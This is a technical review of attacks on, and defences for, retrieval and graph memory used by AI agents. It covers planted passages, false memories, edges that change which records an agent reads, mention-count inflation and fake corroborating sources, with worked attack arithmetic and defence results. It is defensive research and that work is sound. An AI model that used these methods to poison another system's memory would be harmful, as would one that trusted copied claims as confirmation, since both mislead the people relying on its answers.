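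Assigning the labels requires knowing which sources are questionable. Liang and colleagues knew because they had written the poisoned text themselves. A builder would have to score each source by its history or type, and would sometimes give a 3 to an honest source and a 5 to a compromised one. The paper reports no clean accuracy for this test, so the harm from mislabelling is unknown. Liang and colleagues call the tested defence a simplified version of one that would attach trust scores to entities, relations and summaries, use them in retrieval, and tell the model to express uncertainty when equally trusted sources conflict.

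### An approved list for building regulations

The fullest test of a filter is the experiment on British building rules in He's thesis. LightRAG indexed two volumes of official guidance, from which a language model extracted about 12,000 entities and 23,000 relations. The author wrote 150 questions with checkable answers, such as the minimum width of an escape stair, and registered the hypotheses and pass marks before the first attack. To pass, a defence had to cut attack success to half its undefended rate or to 10 percent, whichever was lower. A separate test allowed clean accuracy to drop by less than five points.

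The experiment combined three defences:

- An origin filter acted on the passages that LightRAG retrieved.
- A graph check compared numbers in the retrieved edges with a table of 145 authoritative values, and deleted edges that conflicted.
- An answer check used a small language model to test whether the cited evidence supported each sentence of the finished answer. If it could not confirm a sentence, the system withheld the answer and advised the user to consult the original text.

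The origin filter scores each passage by its similarity to the question, plus a trust term, minus a penalty for oddity, each with its own multiplier. The trust term is 2 for a passage whose file is on the approved list with a matching hash, and −1 for a passage that traces to nothing on the list. This gap is so wide that the trust term works as a hard filter rather than a weight. In one defended run, the candidates for each poisoned question included about 55 planted passages, and none reached the model.

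The tests ran each of the eight combinations three times on an index with planted passages aimed at 72 of the 150 questions. Refusals count as wrong answers in the accuracy columns.

| Defences in use | Attack success | Refusals, poisoned questions | Accuracy, poisoned questions | Accuracy, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 0% | 42% | 90% |
| Origin filter | 2.3% | 0% | 86% | 92% |
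| Graph check | 16.7% | 0% | 45% | 87% |
| Answer check | 4.6% | 72% | 5% | 15% |
| Origin filter, graph check | 1.9% | 1% | 84% | 91% |
| Origin filter, answer check | 0% | 77% | 19% | 32% |
| Graph check, answer check | 4.6% | 69% | 7% | 18% |
| All three | 0% | 80% | 17% | 23% |

The origin filter alone doubled accuracy on the poisoned questions without refusing any. Accuracy rose much more than attack success fell because the poison often displaced the correct value without replacing it with the attacker's, and the strict success rate excludes those cases.

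The answer check met the pass mark by withholding answers. It released a sentence only if the evidence positively supported it, but LightRAG cites whole files, so the checker compared each sentence with much unrelated text and usually could not confirm it. It found no contradictions in the main run. Added to the origin filter, it cut accuracy on poisoned questions from 86 to 19 percent by withholding answers that would have been right. Without the filter, 115 wrong answers passed the check, and 110 of them cited a planted passage that did support them. A checker given only the relevant passage would probably withhold fewer answers, but it would still pass wrong answers like these.

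The graph check made no measurable difference. Its table covered about half of the questions, and the planted text stated that a rule applied in different circumstances, which a table of numbers could not contradict. The check also deleted only edges, so the model could still read the planted passages.

On an unpoisoned index, the origin filter did not change clean accuracy, but the statistical margin allowed for a loss of up to 4.64 points, just inside the limit of five. The result was also close to automatic, because every genuine passage was on the approved list and got the same 2 points, so only the oddity penalty could reorder them. That penalty applied to near-duplicates and to passages that ranked high on one of LightRAG's search paths but were missing from the others. In a registered variant that used the global graph path for this comparison instead of the local one, clean accuracy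 fell by 32 points. The approved list might have done as well without the penalty, but the experiment did not separate their effects.

The defence was tested only against the attack through shared relations, not against plain text poisoning, which had succeeded more often. The filter would probably have excluded that text too, since it does not check a document's content. For the same reason, the author's attempts to rewrite the poison to look less suspicious did not make it more successful against the full defence. Each attempt was a single pass with no feedback, and none tried to get a document onto the approved list, which is the obvious way to beat this filter.

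### How withheld documents still reached the model

With the origin filter on, five of the 216 answers to poisoned questions still gave the attacker's value, and none of the five cited a planted passage. The author later captured everything the model received for two such questions, three times each. In all six captures, the false claim appeared in LightRAG's descriptions of entities or relationships, never in a passage.

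LightRAG writes these merged descriptions when it builds the index, and they carry no provenance. The filter acts later and only on passages, so the claims from a document it withholds are already in the graph.

Genuine text got past the filter the same way. The author indexed a real 2026 amendment to the regulations and wrote 20 questions that depended on it. The system answered 3 correctly without the amendment, 16 with it on the approved list, and 17 with it indexed but off the list, when the filter should have withheld it. For 16 of the 20 questions, the amendment had distinctive wording that could be searched for. With the amendment off the list, that wording reached the model through the graph descriptions for 14 of those questions and through passages for none.

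So the filter seemed harmless on these questions because it let the amendment through. If the filter were fixed to block it, the score would presumably drop towards the 3 in 20 that the system managed without the amendment. The filter cannot distinguish a new forgery from a new amendment, since neither is on the list, and in a field like building regulation users often need the newest documents most.

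The thesis recommends checking documents through an authenticated and logged process before indexing them, and giving the graph's descriptions their own provenance records. Checking documents works well where one publisher issues the rules, because staff can confirm a new amendment with that publisher. It is harder for trade news, where nobody keeps a definitive list of genuine articles.

### A weight that did nothing, then too much

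Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, reports that ranking by provenance protected an AI agent's memory no better than no defence. The failure occurred in the default setting of Aegis, an open-source memory system that Karunanidhi's own company develops. In this test, Aegis searched plain stored text and, unlike the other systems here, used no graph.

The test used 120 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark in which each answer is somewhere in about 50 past chat sessions. For each question, a language model wrote three short exchanges that gave a wrong answer in ordinary words. In one, a user had 15 Spotify playlists when the true number was 20. These 360 false memories made up 1.2 percent of the store and cut accuracy from 85 to 30 percent. Aegis also screens new memories for suspicious content. This screening stopped none of the 360, though it had caught 83 percent of hidden instructions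 in a separate test.

Aegis ranks memories by a sum, in which the two terms that matter here are

0.60 × similarity + 0.15 × trust

Trust is 0.7 for the user's own conversations and 0 for material from the web, outside tools or other agents. A trusted memory therefore starts with a bonus of 0.15 × 0.7 = 0.105. An untrusted memory can offset that with a similarity advantage of 0.105 ÷ 0.60 = 0.175. The false memories reused the wording of the questions, which gave them a similarity advantage of 0.32 over the genuine evidence, so they still ranked higher.

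Karunanidhi then raised the trust weight to 0.35 and lowered the similarity weight to 0.45, so an attacker would need an advantage of 0.54. The table shows accuracy at each setting and in two further tests that changed what counted as untrusted.

| Contents of the memory | No trust weight | Weight 0.15 | Weight 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False memories, all untrusted | 30.0% | 31.7% | 47.5% |
| The same, plus harmless untrusted chat | 31.7% | not run | 70.0% |
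| No false memories, but the true answers are untrusted | 85.8% | not run | 4.2% |

In the second row, about 94 percent of the untrusted memories were harmless and the weight still helped, so the label did not work only because everything untrusted was poison. But none of them held an answer, so pushing them down also cleared away distractions, and Karunanidhi treats 70 percent as an upper bound.

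The third row shows a more worrying result. When the genuine evidence arrived through an untrusted channel, none of it survived the ranking for any of the 120 questions. The bonus for trusted memories had grown to 0.245, more than half the maximum of 0.45 that similarity could contribute, and each question's store of roughly 250 exchanges contained enough trusted text to fill every place. The model declined to answer in 96 percent of cases, which is at least safer than inventing an answer.

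Karunanidhi describes the higher weight as a hard exclusion of untrusted content. It did exclude all the legitimate untrusted evidence, but some of the poison got through because it resembled the questions. In the first test, false memories still made up 8.8 percent of what the model read, down from 20 percent.

Karunanidhi concludes that no additive weight of this kind would work, because the advantage an attacker can gain by echoing a question is about as large as the normal spread of similarity within a memory. That conclusion rests on only two settings and one embedding model (the software that measures similarity), though the arithmetic makes it plausible. The paper instead suggests capping untrusted material at a fixed share of the places in the model's context. Trusted evidence would keep most of the space, and an untrusted source could still supply the answer when nothing else did.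 The cap is untested in both the paper and the thesis on building rules, and it may help only modestly, because a single planted passage per question was enough for text poisoning to succeed 11 to 16 percent of the time in the thesis's undefended tests.

### Why the results differ

The building-regulations filter and Aegis both add a trust term to the similarity score, and most of the difference in their results comes from the size of that term. The filter's trust term was large enough to push every planted passage out of the model's context. Aegis's default trust term was smaller than the advantage an attacker gets by repeating the question. Liang and colleagues labelled passages and left the judgement to the model. Their result fell in between because a label can make a model more sceptical but doesn't remove the false passage.

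The tests also differ in where the true answers came from. In the main building-regulations runs, every true answer was in an approved document, which is the best case for a filter. Karunanidhi's third test was the worst case, and accuracy collapsed. The amendment test was similar, but the system kept answering because excluded text still reached it through the graph descriptions. A system that stores plain text has no such route, and a graph system that closed it would lose accuracy too.

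Karunanidhi estimates that excluding untrusted sources loses answerable questions in proportion to the share of true answers that come only from those sources. If that share is a tenth, about a tenth of the answerable questions are lost. A builder can therefore estimate the loss in advance by sampling real questions and counting how many depend on untrusted sources.

For the invented manufacturer, that count would probably support a filter that takes ownership edges only from the commercial register. The filter would delay some true facts, since the trade press would report a genuine sale of Tarnbrook before the register did, but the delay would do much less harm than approving a barred owner. No official register exists for news about a supplier's strikes or factory fires, so the same filter would remove most of what the manufacturer wants to know about them.

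Both methods depend on correct labels, so the corrupted register file would pass the filter and receive the highest weight. Karunanidhi assumes that attackers cannot raise their own trust level, but cites Louck (2026), who argues that they can, through the agent's own summaries, trusted tools that repeat their claims, or manufactured corroboration. Even correct labels are not enough in a graph, because one contributor's edges can affect which of another's genuine records the system retrieves. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) found in *Selection Integrity for LLM Graph Memory* that an origin check applied after retrieval kept the correct record for only 17 percent of attacked queries, against 50 percent with no check.

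## How one contributor's edges change which of another's facts are read

The origin check that Fei and colleagues tested did more harm than good because edges both state facts and determine which records many retrieval systems fetch.

Suppose several departments at the invented manufacturer share one graph memory, and the screening agent reads the five highest-ranked records about each supplier. The register's entry naming Oskeld as Tarnbrook's owner ranks fifth. The memory also holds a genuine old article from when Tarnbrook's founders owned the company. Someone with an ordinary account adds a few edges between Tarnbrook and that article, which raises the article to fifth place and pushes the register entry down to sixth. The agent then reads five genuine records, none of which mentions Oskeld.

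A provenance check on those five records would find nothing wrong. Wang and colleagues' check, for example, blocks a high-risk action if any record supporting it has an untrusted ancestor, and the old article has none. Their own system ranks records by text similarity and trust, so the added edges would not affect it, but the same check would miss the problem in a system that follows edges. Fei and colleagues point out that tracking the influence of edges too would not help, because the software would end up labelling every selected record with every writer in the shared memory.

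### Ranking by random walk

Personalized PageRank, a variant of the algorithm developed for Google's search engine, is a common way to rank records by following edges. *Equivalence of Personalized PageRank and Successor Representations* (2025) describes it as a random walk that starts from one node and regularly restarts there. A node's score is the long-run probability that the walk is at that node.

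*From RAG to Memory* (Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues, 2025) introduced HippoRAG 2, which ranks passages this way. Its graph has separate nodes for passages and for the phrases that a language model extracts from them, with an edge from each passage to every phrase in it. HippoRAG 2 finds the triples that best match a question, and a language model discards the irrelevant ones. The walk starts from phrases in the remaining triples and, with less weight, from passages whose text resembles the question. On questions that require combining several passages, HippoRAG 2 scores about 7 points higher than strong text search, so builders have a reason to keep the walk despite its risks.

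The score of a node *v* is

score(*v*) = *a* · start(*v*) + (1 − *a*) · Σ score(*u*) · weight(*u*, *v*) / total(*u*)

Here *a* is the chance of restarting at each step, which is one half in HippoRAG 2, and start(*v*) is the share of restarts that land on *v*. The sum runs over every node *u* with an edge to *v*, and total(*u*) is the combined weight of all of *u*'s edges. Each node therefore divides the score it passes on among its neighbours in proportion to the weights of its edges to them. The scores add up to 1, so any rise in a record's score lowers the combined score of the other nodes by the same amount.

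### The flip condition

Suppose a writer adds an edge of weight *W* from each starting entity *s* to a chosen record. The record gains approximately

(1 − *a*) · Σ score(*s*) · *W* / (*W* + total(*s*))

A record enters the selection when its gain in score exceeds the gap between its old score and the score of the lowest-ranked selected record. Fei and colleagues call this the flip condition.

They work through a question from HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need more than one passage. The walk had five starting entities. Four were small, with a total edge weight of 3 and a score of about 0.001 each. The fifth was a hub, with a total edge weight of 20 and a score of 0.012. The writer added one edge of weight 1 from each entity to a wrong record:

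- Each small entity contributed 0.001 × 1/4 = 0.00025, so the four together contributed 0.001.
- The hub contributed 0.012 × 1/21, or about 0.00057.
- Half of the combined 0.00157 is 0.00079.

The gap was 0.00076, so the condition predicted that the wrong record would get in, and it ranked fifth. The correct record stayed first, so this change displaced only a less important passage.

Adding more weight brings diminishing returns, because *W* / (*W* + total(*s*)) can never exceed 1. The most a writer can gain this way is (1 − *a*) times the starting entities' combined score. A maintainer can compute this limit before any attack. On the four graphs that Fei and colleagues tested first, this calculation marked as vulnerable between 84 and 97 percent of the questions ranked by random walk. The share measured at the largest weight was within 4 points of the calculated share on each graph.

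### How well the condition predicts changes

The researchers then tested the condition on a new graph, built from 1,000 HotpotQA training questions, and made their predictions before attacking it. With edges of weight 1, they predicted that 34.2 percent of the targeted selections would change, and 35.5 percent did. With edges of weight 16, they predicted 79.4 percent and measured 84.7 percent, the largest error among the eight weights. The predictions were too low because the formula ignores the part of the walk that returns to the record along the new edges.

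The condition also ranked individual questions by risk with an AUC of 0.99. This means that a randomly chosen selection that changed had a higher risk score than a randomly chosen one that did not about 99% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The test covered 732 questions. Another 252 matched no entity in the graph, so HippoRAG 2 fell back on plain text search, which added edges cannot affect.

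A writer can change the selection without direct access to the edges. In another test, the writer added one short passage for each starting entity, and HippoRAG 2's own extraction software turned the passages into edges. On 36.5 percent of 200 questions, the selection changed but included none of the writer's passages, which Fei and colleagues call an unseen change. Similar passages about unrelated entities changed nothing.

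The same reasoning applies to the communities in GraphRAG. The Leiden algorithm groups nodes that share more edges with one another than chance would predict, so a writer can move an entity into the wrong group by adding edges to it. The median number of edges needed was at most two. In a test that used Graphiti to extract the edges, ordinary conversation was enough to move entities. After one speaker remarked, "Apparently Prius and cabin go hand in hand now", the Prius moved from a community of 60 entities to one of three, and a question about the other speaker's car brought up the wrong summary. Three such messages moved half of the targeted entities.

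### Which systems are exposed

Added edges can change a selection if they can bring new candidates into consideration or if a candidate's score keeps rising as it gains edges. Fei and colleagues applied this test to the code of ten retrieval methods, then attacked all ten, and each behaved as predicted.

| System | Exposed | Not exposed |
|---|---|---|
| HippoRAG 2 | Random walk | Text search used when no entity matches |
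| Graphiti | Ranking by number of mentions | Combined text and keyword ranking; distance from a chosen node |
| Mem0 | Graph relations, once they exceed the search limit | Text similarity |
| GraphRAG | Global search; local search | None tested |
| LightRAG | None tested | Local search |

Edges affect Graphiti's distance ranking, but their influence is restricted because text search picks the candidates and closeness to the chosen node earns only a limited bonus. LightRAG is in the last column because edges cannot change which of other people's passages it selects. It is still vulnerable to planted text, which KEPo used successfully against its local search.

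### From a changed selection to a wrong answer

Changed selections often do no harm, because a correct record often stays among the five, as it did in the worked example. On HotpotQA, edges aimed at a wrong record changed most selections but made only 3.1 percent of the previously correct answers wrong. On MuSiQue, they made 19.8 percent wrong. When the agent had to enter transfers in a test ledger, the edges misdirected 22 of the 499 transfers it would otherwise have made correctly. A check on the origin of each record allowed all 22.

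Ranking facts by number of mentions proved much more fragile. Graphiti's interface for adding a fact merges an exact copy into the existing fact and counts one more mention. In recorded conversations between two people, one speaker pushed the correct fact out of the ten that the model reads by resubmitting a median of five facts that the other had already stated. Of 66 answers that had been right, 70 percent became wrong, compared with 2 percent after harmless additions, even though the model had read no new facts. The test used only the 162 of 430 questions for which ten resubmissions were enough to displace the correct fact, so the 70 percent does not describe questions in general.

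Zep, the company that develops Graphiti, does not use this ranking by default in its commercial service. Zep's *Searching the Graph* documents a default that combines text and keyword rankings, one of the methods that resisted added edges. When the service ranks by mentions, it counts only the messages that the calling application lists, so an attacker's repetitions matter only if they are in that list.

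Software that retires outdated facts gives a writer another way to change which facts are read. In the same conversations, one contradicting message from the other speaker led Graphiti to mark the correct fact as no longer valid in 158 of 187 cases. An application that searched only valid facts then got 64 percent of its previously correct answers wrong, compared with 5 percent after an unrelated message. This happened even when an origin check removed every fact that the other speaker supported.

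### Why dropping facts near suspicious edges backfired

The origin check that did worse than no defence, which Fei and colleagues call a provenance gate, drops any selected record that lies close to a suspicious edge. They tested it on 694 questions about the two-person conversations, treating one speaker as the attacker. In the attack tests they flagged exactly the attacker's edges, which gave the gate an unrealistic advantage. Without an attack, the correct record was among the top five for about 59 percent of questions. Edges aimed at a wrong record cut this to 50 percent, and the gate, at its middle setting, cut it further to 17 percent.

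At its narrowest setting, the gate dropped only the record that the attacker had promoted, and the figure recovered to 54 percent. The middle setting also dropped records that shared an entity with either end of a flagged edge. But the attacker had attached one end to the entities that the question was about. The correct record usually mentioned those entities too, so the attacker could in effect make the gate drop it.

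Answer accuracy also fell, by 2.4 points under the attack alone and by 17.7 points under the attack with the gate. A gate that acts after ranking can only drop records, so it cannot restore one that the attack has pushed out. When the researchers instead deleted the flagged edges and ranked again, the correct record returned to the top five for 59.1 percent of questions.

Similarly, Chalef (2026) argues in *Defending Agent Memory Against Poisoning* that a flood of planted text can push genuine records out of the list of candidates even if a later filter catches every planted one, because the excluded records still occupy places in the list. Zep's *Memory security best practices* therefore recommends filtering by source during the search and keeping each user's conversations in a separate graph. Separate graphs remove the problem but also the benefit of sharing. More than half the questions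 in the conversation test needed something the other speaker had said.

### The own-records rule

On the web, authors control only the links on their own pages, so a network of spam pages can pass on only the PageRank that those pages receive. A shared graph memory has no such limit, because any writer can add an edge between two nodes that belong to other people. Fei and colleagues restore the limit with the "own-records" rule. When the software ranks records for one party, it counts an edge written by another party only if the edge connects to one of the writer's own records.

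In the invented example, the edges from Tarnbrook to the old article would not count in the screening agent's search, because the person who added them wrote neither the article nor the register entry. If the same person wrote a note about Tarnbrook, the edge joining the note to Tarnbrook would count. The agent could then find the note, but the note would carry its author's name.

The rule also has to control where the walk starts. A walk that restarts at another party's passage ends there, so that passage's similarity to the question adds no weight to its neighbours. HippoRAG 2 also divides an entity's starting weight among the passages that name it, and the rule leaves passages by parties the searcher does not trust out of that division. Against a writer who added 20 passages for each starting entity, filtering the edges alone raised unseen changes from 26.5 to 62 percent of questions,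 while the complete rule cut them to 8 percent.

For PageRank, Fei and colleagues prove a limit on what the writer can still change:

total change in other records' scores ≤ (2 / *a*) × (score of the writer's records before + after)

The right-hand side counts only the writer's records that touch an edge the writer added or reweighted, and only walks that start outside the writer's records. The left-hand side adds up every rise and fall in the scores of other people's records. The limit applies as long as the write leaves the starting weights of those records alone. If the write changes them, the limit grows by the amount of the change. With *a* at one half, the multiplier is 4, so swapping two records separated by 0.00076 would require the writer's records to have scores totalling at least 0.00019 before and after the change, which is a small total. The limit is loose, and in the reported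 tests actual changes never exceeded about a tenth of what it allowed. Its main value is that a writer whose records the walk never reaches cannot change the selection by adding edges.

### What the rule costs and assumes

The table compares the defences on the two-person conversations. The first column gives recall, the share of the records needed for an answer that appear in the top five. The other two columns show how often the top five includes a correct record under two kinds of attack.

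| Defence | Recall, no attack | Attack promoting a wrong record | Attack on an entity in the correct record |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5% | 50.1% | 47.2% |
| Refuse everything the other speaker writes | 21.5% | 31.7% | 31.7% |
| Keep the other speaker's records, remove their edges | 33.1% | 47.8% | 47.8% |
| Gate, narrowest setting | 21.0% | 54.2% | 47.2% |
| Gate, middle setting | 0.1% | 16.9% | 0.6% |
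| Own-records rule | 39.6% | 58.6% | 58.8% |

The gate's recall figures assume that it flags all of the other speaker's edges, which it would have to do if it could not distinguish good edges from bad.

The rule did not measurably reduce recall here, though the margin of error allowed for a loss of about one point. Recall fell more when the searcher depended on connections that somebody else had drawn, by as much as 3.2 points on two graphs whose passages the researchers divided between two writers. The extra ranking took 0.04 to 0.05 seconds per question, or 1.9 to 3.2 percent of total response time.

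The rule adds more computation in systems that summarize communities, because each party needs its own communities. In the Graphiti test, summarizing them took about 46 language-model calls per party. Without any attack, the rule reduced the share of questions for which the system showed the right community from 84.5 to 71 percent. Accuracy fell by 1.1 points, which could be chance, but it started at only 10.7 percent, so the test could hardly have detected a large loss.

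The rule depends on provenance records that identify the writer of every edge and of every change to an existing one. For an extracted edge, the writer is whoever wrote the source text. At the manufacturer, news-loader writes every edge that comes from the trade press, so a rule based on that account would treat all the articles as one party's work, and it would have to use the publisher instead. Graphiti's list of source messages for each fact helps, but Zep includes messages that only repeated or contradicted the fact, so software applying the rule would still have to separate those roles. Fei and colleagues found that the version of Graphiti they tested did not record whose message had made a fact expire, and they worked it out themselves.

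Ignoring other people's changes also delays true corrections. If the trade press reported a real sale of Tarnbrook, the rule would stop that report from retiring the register's older entry. The agent could find both and would need another way to choose between them.

### What a writer who knows the rule can still do

A writer who knows the rule can still attach many of their own records to the entities in a question. More of the walk's steps then go back and forth between those entities and the writer's records, and fewer reach records further away. Fei and colleagues call this silencing. The writer cannot choose which record replaces the correct one, and an operator can compute in advance which questions are vulnerable. On the conversation graphs, 9.7 percent of questions were vulnerable. Reaching all of them took thousands of records, more than the conversations contained, which a limit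 on writing should catch.

On about three quarters of the affected questions, the model would also see something the attacker had written earlier, which an origin check could examine. On 2.4 percent of questions, the correct record disappeared and the model saw nothing the attacker had written. A writer who tailored up to 1,024 records to each question achieved this on at most 9.5 percent. No filter can completely prevent silencing while keeping the writer's legitimate records fully connected, but Fei and colleagues suggest capping the weight one writer may attach to an entity.

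The rule also doesn't protect against a false record that the agent reads under its author's own name, or against edges from a compromised trusted account. Its limit applies to each writer separately, so a person with ten accounts gets ten allowances.

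## What makes two sources independent

One person with ten accounts can also defeat the simplest corroboration rule, which is to trust an edge once two sources support it. If the manufacturer adopts that rule for ownership edges, whoever forged the notice of Tarnbrook's sale can satisfy it by posting the notice on a second website. The forger may not need to, because news sites often copy one another and each copy looks like another source.

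Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, measured how much of the news is copied. They compared overlapping five-word sequences in 200,000 English articles from 6,877 outlets and matched 18.9 percent of the articles to a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample held only about 28 percent of the collection and left out the matching article for many copies. An AI assistant classified 150 of the matched pairs, and two of the researchers checked some of its labels. In 52 pairs both outlets had run the same news-agency story, in 40 they had the same owner, in 22 they had licensed the same piece, and in 8 they had reproduced the same press release. One pair came from an aggregator, and 27 were false matches caused by text such as login pages.

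Language models can mistake copies of one report for confirmation. Metales and colleagues showed four models 80 false claims about invented people, so the models had no prior knowledge to draw on. The table gives the share of these claims that each model accepted. The last column gives the results when a note stated that all the reports were reprints of one wire story.

| Model | One report | Three identical copies | Three copies and the note |
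|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

Llama accepted none of the claims when all three copies carried the name of the same outlet, so it was responding to the number of different outlet names. Gemini 2.5 Pro made good use of the note, but the researchers had written it, and a working system would have to discover for itself that the reports were reprints. Newer models may do better. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) found a related weakness in 13 open-weight models. These models normally prefer government and newspaper sources to social media, but repeating a claim from the less credible sources was enough to reverse that preference.

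*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) treats two sources as independent if their support comes from separate acts of gathering evidence, such as different interviews, measurements or datasets. Reposts, paraphrases and articles based on one press release share an "evidence root" and count as one source. A reporter therefore adds a source by telephoning both Tarnbrook and Merrowby, but not by rewriting the forged notice.

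To corroborate a claim, a second source must be independent and must also address the same claim. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) makes this point about medical evidence, where a second trial corroborates a claim only if its result applies to the claim and agrees with it. An independent filing showing that Merrowby holds 30 percent of Tarnbrook's shares would not confirm that Merrowby owns the company.

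### Shared mistakes as evidence of copying

Copying between sources is rarely disclosed, so database researchers have tried to infer it from the data. Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues (2009), in *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, compare the problem to a teacher marking a multiple-choice quiz. Two pupils with the same wrong answers have probably copied, because there are many ways to be wrong, whereas two with the same right answers may both have studied.

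Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015), in *Data Fusion*, turned this idea into a Bayesian calculation. In their model, two sources each give the true value with probability *A*, each fact has *n* equally likely false values, and a copier copies any given value with probability *c*. The table gives the results for *A* = 0.8, *n* = 10 and *c* = 0.8.

| What the two sources give | Probability if independent | Probability if one copies | Ratio |
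|---|---|---|---|
| The same true value | *A*² = 0.64 | *cA* + (1 − *c*)*A*² = 0.768 | 1.2 |
| The same false value | (1 − *A*)²/*n* = 0.004 | *c*(1 − *A*) + (1 − *c*)(1 − *A*)²/*n* = 0.161 | 40 |
| Different values | The remainder, 0.356 | (1 − *c*) × 0.356 = 0.071 | 0.2 |

Each ratio is the factor by which one such observation multiplies the odds of copying. Suppose two business directories list the owners of the same ten companies and agree on nine. If all nine shared answers are true, the combined factor is 1.2⁹ × 0.2, or about 1.03, so the comparison is almost no evidence either way. If two of the nine are false, the factor is 1.2⁷ × 40² × 0.2, or more than 1,000.

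The software then gives a likely copier only the fraction of a vote that it probably supplied on its own, which is 1 − *c* × (probability of copying). With *c* at 0.8 and copying nearly certain, the second directory counts for about a fifth of a vote.

All of this requires knowing which values are true and how accurate each source is, but neither is known at the start. The software first gives every source the same accuracy, then repeatedly estimates copying, truth and accuracy from one another until the accuracies settle. Dong and colleagues tested the method on the author lists that 877 online bookstores gave for 1,263 books, and checked the results against the covers of 100 of them. A majority vote was right for 71 percent of those 100 books. Weighting stores by accuracy raised this to 79 percent, discounting copies instead raised it to 83 percent, and doing both raised it to 87 percent.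 Also giving partial credit for similar author lists raised it to 89 percent. However, the bookstores presumably copied for convenience and had no reason to hide it.

### Where copy detection fails

The method finds little evidence of copying when the copied source is accurate. If the commercial register is almost always right, its copiers share almost no mistakes with it. With *A* at 0.97 in the example above, the ratio for a shared true value falls from 1.2 to 1.02, so even long agreement is weak evidence of copying. The software would keep counting the copies as separate confirmations. If someone then corrupted a row in the register, the copies would repeat the false value, and the software would probably accept it because so many sources agreed. *Fusing Data with Correlations* (Pochampally, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2015) also notes that methods based on common mistakes do poorly when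 sources share true data.

A careful attacker can exploit the same gap by running two business directories, filling both with accurate public data and giving each a few harmless errors that the other lacks. Every difference divides the odds of copying by five. The only false value the two share is the Merrowby edge, and if the directories outvote the register on Tarnbrook, the software will not count that edge as a mistake.

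Berti-Equille (2026), in *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?*, describes a circularity in weighing votes from AI agents built on the same language model. When these related agents are in the majority, their answers are taken as true, so they appear to share no errors and keep their full votes. Berti-Equille groups agents by the model they run on, or by how often they agree whether or not they are right, and counts each group as about one vote. With 13 agents answering 10,000 general-knowledge exam questions, this raised accuracy to 70.7 percent, from 67.4 percent for a majority vote.

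Discounting a group lowered accuracy whenever the largest group was also the most accurate, and Berti-Equille found no statistic that could identify those cases without known answers. On three of the four benchmarks, picking the single best agent with 20 questions whose answers were known worked better than every voting method tested. The manufacturer might likewise learn more about its sources by having staff verify 20 ownership facts than by comparing the sources with one another.

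Comparing texts can also reveal copies, without estimating which claims are true. Metales and colleagues' software recognised 92 percent of 200 articles that they had edited the way newspapers edit agency copy, but none of the rewrites that three language models produced from the same articles. The researchers then measured what share of the people, places and organisations named in a later report were missing from the earlier one. This separated machine rewrites from independent reports of the same event almost perfectly, but it caught only 17 percent of the ordinary articles that derived from a shared source.

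They also inserted claims into a stream of 15,084 real articles, used both tests to group suspected copies, and gave phi4 only one report from each group. The share of false claims it accepted fell from 57–67 percent to 9 percent when the attacker used copies and to 14 percent when the attacker used rewrites. It fell only to 34 percent when the rewrites contained invented details, because new names make a rewrite look like fresh reporting. Neither test can detect collusion between outlets that write their own stories.

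Evidence of copying is a good reason for a corroboration rule to count two sources as one, but failing to find any doesn't justify counting them as two.

### Many pages, one reader

*Knowledge Vault* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2014) describes a knowledge graph that Google built automatically from the web. It held 1.6 billion candidate triples, of which the system gave 271 million a probability of at least 0.9. Comparing every pair among more than a billion pages to detect copying was impractical, so the system counted each triple once per web domain. This stops someone from raising a triple's count by adding pages to one blog, but not by registering more domains.

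*From Data Fusion to Knowledge Fusion* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015) examined triples that 12 programs had extracted from web pages, counting each pairing of a program with a page as one source. Of 25 false triples it checked, only one was really on the page. The programs had introduced the other errors, for example by confusing a Broadway show with the novel of the same name. Because a program can repeat a mistake on thousands of pages, a large number of sources was weaker evidence than it seemed. Triples with 100 sources were true only about 60 percent of the time, and those with 1,000 about 75 percent. Among triples with the same number of sources, those extracted by at least eight programs were on average 70 percent more accurate than those extracted by only one.

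Using several extractors has limits because they can make the same mistake. Pochampally and colleagues give an example in which five programs read one Wikipedia page about Barack Obama. Four extracted the triple (Obama, administered by, John G. Roberts), presumably from a sentence about the oath of office. Agreement among extractors can help confirm that a page makes a claim, but not that the claim is true.

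A model can use agreement among both pages and extractors if it estimates their errors separately. *Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with eight pages and five extractors. Four pages give Obama's nationality as American, two give it as Kenyan, and two don't mention it, but after extraction errors each country has 12 votes. The model estimates how accurate each page is and how often each extractor misses or invents claims. Two poor extractors produce half of the Kenyan votes. Because the other three largely agree with one another, the model can discount those votes as probable extraction errors.

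Using one language model to read every document can introduce the same error into claims from independent sources. If the model misreads "in talks to buy" as "bought", ten accurate, independent articles about the talks become ten sources for a sale that did not happen.

### Counting control domains

Copy detection estimates dependence from what sources publish. In *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) instead count how many separate parties an attacker would have to compromise.

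Each statement that supports a fact has a dependency set, which contains every control domain that would let an attacker who controlled it remove the statement. When a country's sanctions list merely repeats a United Nations listing, the set contains both the country and the UN. The strength of the evidence is the size of the smallest group of domains that includes at least one member of every dependency set, known as a minimum hitting set.

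Suppose four sources state that Merrowby owns Tarnbrook:

| Source | Control domains that could remove it |
|---|---|
| Commercial register | Register |
| News report based on the register | Newspaper, register |
| Aggregator that republishes the register | Aggregator, register |
| Audit filing | Auditor |

The count is two, because no single domain appears in all four rows, but every row includes the register or the auditor. Adding fifty websites that copy the register would not change the count. If the auditor too had taken the owner's name from the register, the count would be one.

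The number of independent sources could fall to one in a less obvious way if the register records whatever Tarnbrook's officers file and the auditor also relied on those officers. Tarnbrook would then belong in every row, and the company with the strongest motive to hide its owner would control all the evidence.

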